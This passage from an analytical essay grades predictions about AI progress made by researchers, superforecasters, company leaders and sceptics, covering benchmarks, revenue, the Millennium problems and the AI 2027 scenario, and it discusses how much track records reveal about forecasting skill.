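| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

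Their forecasts were too high on some benchmarks and too low on others, as one would expect from a group with no strong bias in either direction. The RE-Bench result is a little uncertain because it covers only five of the seven problems and nobody had tested the newest models on it.

The clear failure was the revenue forecast, and an outdated baseline explains only part of the error. The survey listed the companies' starting revenue as $4.7 billion, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone had about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Many respondents assumed that revenue would at most triple, which would have brought the $6.4 billion to $19.2 billion. It grew about 4.8-fold. Even people who expected AI to transform the world by 2030 didn't expect revenue to grow this fast.

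The respondents overestimated how much the public would worry about AI, though. Some had expected job losses and safety fears to make it a leading political issue in 2025, which didn't happen.

Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. Epoch AI suggests one reason why AGI dates and benchmark forecasts needn't be linked. A person who thinks benchmarks have little to do with AGI can expect AGI to take decades and still predict high scores. This makes it hard to use last year's results to decide whose AGI date to believe.

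### Famous problems in mathematics

The largest miss on record comes from AI Impacts' December 2024 survey. Todd reports that the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. This seems to have happened in 2026, roughly 28 years early.

LEAP asked a similar question in August and September 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Experts differed widely about 2030, with a quarter putting the chance at 50% or more and another quarter at 10% or less. Superforecasters and the public gave much the same median answers as the experts. Todd's own estimate was 7% by the end of 2027, which he calls "woefully off".

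The written explanations are more revealing than the numbers because they show which arguments failed. Doubters pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven Millennium problems in 25 years. A mathematician on the panel said that gifted teenagers solve Olympiad questions in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take up a whole career. Others thought AI would need an entirely new architecture. One cited a June 2025 statement by the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of the problems. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof 15 months later.

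The optimists relied on a remark by Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. He said in January 2025 that his team and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and would need a year or a year and a half. The problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes. His date was off by about two months, but a rival company solved it. Panellists who dismissed the remark as corporate talk would have forecast better by taking it seriously.

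Whether these forecasts can be scored yet depends on what counts as solved. OpenAI's agents translated their Navier–Stokes proof into Lean, but in late October Todd still described the result as not formally validated and said that could take several years. The November proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has firmer support because outsiders have checked it. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after a solution is published before giving an award, and its only award so far came more than seven years after the solution. Some panellists gave low odds for 2027 because of this delay. Their forecast could still prove correct if the question requires official recognition, but that would not be evidence of how good AI is at mathematics.

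Few people saw this coming. Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one who did. Gary Marcus had dismissed Schmidt's July 2025 forecast as "pure fantasy". But many people make bold predictions, so it is easy to find someone afterwards who was right. Aidan McLau, for instance, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, and none did.

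### Company leaders' deadlines

Among company leaders' forecasts whose deadlines have passed, the best-known did badly. jessicata, who grades AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) have each scored some of them. The ledger is the weaker source because it names no author and uses two AI models to check its verdicts, but it is hard to fault on these cases.

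Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Both graders count this as wrong, but they used his original deadline of September 2025, so we can't tell from their verdicts whether he was off by a few months or several years. Readers of jessicata's post disagreed about what he meant, because the share of lines is a poor measure of work and "the code" could be Anthropic's or everybody's. One reader linked to an analysis claiming that the forecast failed even for lines of code at Anthropic.

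Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 appears only in the ledger, which marks it as missed. The forecast is hard to grade because some companies already used coding agents that year and his wording sets no threshold for how many would be enough. If joining the workforce is read strictly, as doing a job with little supervision, the low success rates OpenAI reported for its own agents as late as March 2026 support the ledger's verdict.

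Elon Musk's predicted date for AI surpassing humans has moved back by a year each year. In 2024 he said AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, which jessicata marks as mostly false. In 2025 he said superintelligence might come that year and would come in 2026 "for sure". By 2026 he was giving the end of 2027. Such a forecast carries almost no information about timing, because he would presumably have made it whatever the models could do.

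Less famous insiders have done better. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that models would be able to work autonomously for an eight-hour day by mid-2026. By METR's measure, he was right if models only need to succeed half the time, but even Mythos fell well short at an 80% success rate.

### How close *AI 2027* came

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, and many readers took it as an extreme scenario. Todd reports that, by the project's own grading, events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as the scenario described. At that rate, the events it places at the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029. That is a very good result for a scenario meant to describe an unusually fast course of events.

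The single percentage averages very different errors. The scenario underestimated revenue, with the leading AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. It also overestimated how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete would grow. Naam says the original forecast had AI completing tasks several months long by now, while METR's latest figure is about a working week, with only a 50% success rate.

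Authors who grade their own forecast may be generous in deciding what counts as a match. These authors had less reason to be generous than most, because they never claimed the scenario was their central expectation. It detailed the course of events they considered most likely, but their median dates were later. In April 2025 the team's rough median for a "superhuman coder" was 2028. By the end of that year Eli Lifland, one of the authors, had published a model in which his median settings put a similar milestone in May 2031. So at least one of them had grown more cautious shortly before the fast progress of 2026.

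### Were leaders out by months and everyone else by years?

Todd's scoring, published on 24 October 2026, favors the company leaders. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders, he writes, were mostly the only ones who were too optimistic, "and only a little."

The comparison isn't quite fair, because a forecast made for only six months ahead can't be off by years. It is fairer to compare how long people expected to wait with how long they actually waited.

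| Forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, December 2024: a major open maths problem | about 29 years | about 2 years |
| LEAP experts, mid-2025: 75% on FrontierMath | at least 4.5 years | at most 15 months |
| LEAP experts, late 2025: 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | 5 years | weeks |
| *AI 2027*, for each ten months of its story | 10 months | 11 to 14 months |
| Company leaders, by Todd's rule of thumb | 6 months | 6 to 18 months |

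Measured this way, Todd's finding still holds for these questions. The experts predicted waits that were at least three and a half times too long, while the leaders predicted waits that were at most three times too short. Greenblatt's forecast was also too slow. In 2025 he expected 50% time horizons to reach two weeks around the start of 2028. If they keep doubling every 3.6 months from about one working week in September 2026, they will reach that length roughly a year earlier.

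But "almost everyone" is an overstatement. The 421 people in the AI Digest's survey were about right on benchmarks. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who took part, also correctly predicted that a one-gigawatt data centre would be running before mid-2026. When the LEAP panel forecast less than a year ahead, as it did with the time horizon in 2026, its errors were also a matter of months. The errors of several years all come from forecasts that looked at least four years ahead.

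The leaders have made hardly any forecasts of that length that can be graded, and the older record of AI pioneers isn't encouraging. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The ledger cites a count in which the number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. That growth shows that hospitals still wanted radiologists, but it doesn't measure how well the software read scans. A forecast Anthropic made in 2025 will soon provide a more direct test. The company said it expected AI by late 2026 or early 2027 that would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and could work on its own for days or weeks.

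jessicata reached almost the opposite conclusion from Todd. Of the 11 predictions about 2025 in that year's grading, eight expected too much of AI. One expected too little, and it was jessicata's own, from 2023, about a word puzzle that reasoning models went on to solve. The two scorers looked at different people. jessicata collected striking statements that people had volunteered, and notes that someone who makes a striking near-term prediction is likely to be an optimist. Todd mostly used panels, which also include people who would never have announced a date in public. Both results can be right, and the practical lesson is to discount a bold date from a person who volunteered it and to move a panel's median forwards.

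### What sceptics got right and wrong

Sceptics said that AI would change the economy slowly, and so far it has. Todd, who thinks nearly everyone underestimated AI, agrees that it has had no large effects on output or employment. Most other forecasters didn't expect any by now either, so the sceptics did better on this point than a few loud optimists, but no better than most experts. One of those optimists predicted in 2025 that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after another six months of improvement.

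Marcus predicted more specifically that no single system would complete more than four of his ten challenges by the end of 2025, and jessicata marks this as correct. A reader thought Claude Opus 4.5 could probably pass the challenge that asks for 10,000 lines of code without bugs, but even then its total would have been well below four.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, says models get more impressive at the speed optimists predict and more useful at the speed pessimists predict. Growth in working hours and OpenAI's success rates on real research tasks fit this pattern well, but revenue doesn't, because it beat both camps' forecasts. Companies may be paying mainly for a few uses, such as programming, where AI already works well enough. Revenue could then grow rapidly without much change in the average workplace.

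Sceptics' forecasts were least accurate when they claimed that AI would never do something or that progress was about to stop. In 2022 Yann LeCun argued that a model trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. The following year, GPT-4 could answer questions about situations like this.

The claims of late 2024 that scaling had ended held up for pretraining for about a year, until the loss of OpenAI's base models began to fall steeply. They were wrong about AI progress in general within weeks, when OpenAI announced o3. METR's 50% time horizon grew roughly 60-fold between o1 and GPT-6 Astra. Todd had argued in early 2025 that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and agents would all keep producing gains until 2028, and none of the four has stopped so far.

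A prediction that scaling will end is bound to come true eventually, so it can be scored only if it has a date. François Chollet, an AI researcher, floated 2026 as the year the AI bubble might burst, adding that what can't go on forever eventually stops. With a few weeks of 2026 left, the AI labs' revenue and spending are still growing several-fold a year. If he next named 2027 and then 2028, his forecasts would be as uninformative as Musk's.

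### How much a track record proves

Many of the numbers above measure the same thing, so they are weaker evidence than they look. If the four AI results from the 2022 tournament were independent, multiplying the probabilities would put the chance of all four happening at about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' forecasts and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. The results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But better language models drove all four, so once one score was high, the others were likely to be high too. If the four amount to a single surprise, the average forecasts are a better guide. The experts' average was 24.6% and the superforecasters' was 9.7%, which favours the experts by only 2.5 to 1. The right ratio is somewhere between the two, probably nearer 2.5 to 1.

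The same problem affects the newer questions. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the Millennium problems all test work that a program can check, which is where reinforcement learning helps most. A forecaster who foresaw those gains would score well on all three without knowing how AI would do in law or nursing. Questions about messier work like this are rare because they are hard to settle, so the record provides the least evidence on the part of the dispute that matters most for AGI.

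The period is also short, and progress during it was unusually fast. Most of these forecasts date from 2025, just as the faster trend was becoming established. Anyone who habitually guessed high would have looked accurate over those 18 months, with or without a good reason for the guess. The same habit would have produced poor forecasts about radiologists between 2016 and 2021, or about green hydrogen between 2022 and 2024.

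These track records also depend on who picks the questions. Todd had published a case for AGI by 2030 and had a reputation to defend, although he does list his own misses. The ledger records the "loudest" predictions, which are the most likely to be silly, and only five of them have been settled. Panels are more trustworthy because the Forecasting Research Institute writes down each question and the rule for settling it before anyone knows the answer. But Todd chose which of its questions to discuss after many of the results were known.

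The most serious limit is that accuracy about next year may not carry over to the next decade. In the tournament, people's accuracy on the 38 settled questions had close to zero correlation with their views on the risks to humanity by 2100. Those questions weren't about AGI dates, but the AI Digest's survey comes closer, and its respondents with short and long timelines did equally well. A one-year forecast mostly requires knowing the current trend, while a ten-year forecast depends on whether chips, money and ideas keep coming and whether AI speeds up its own development. No question settled so far has tested anyone's judgement on those factors.

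The tournament's next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is very weak evidence that they are the better forecasters.
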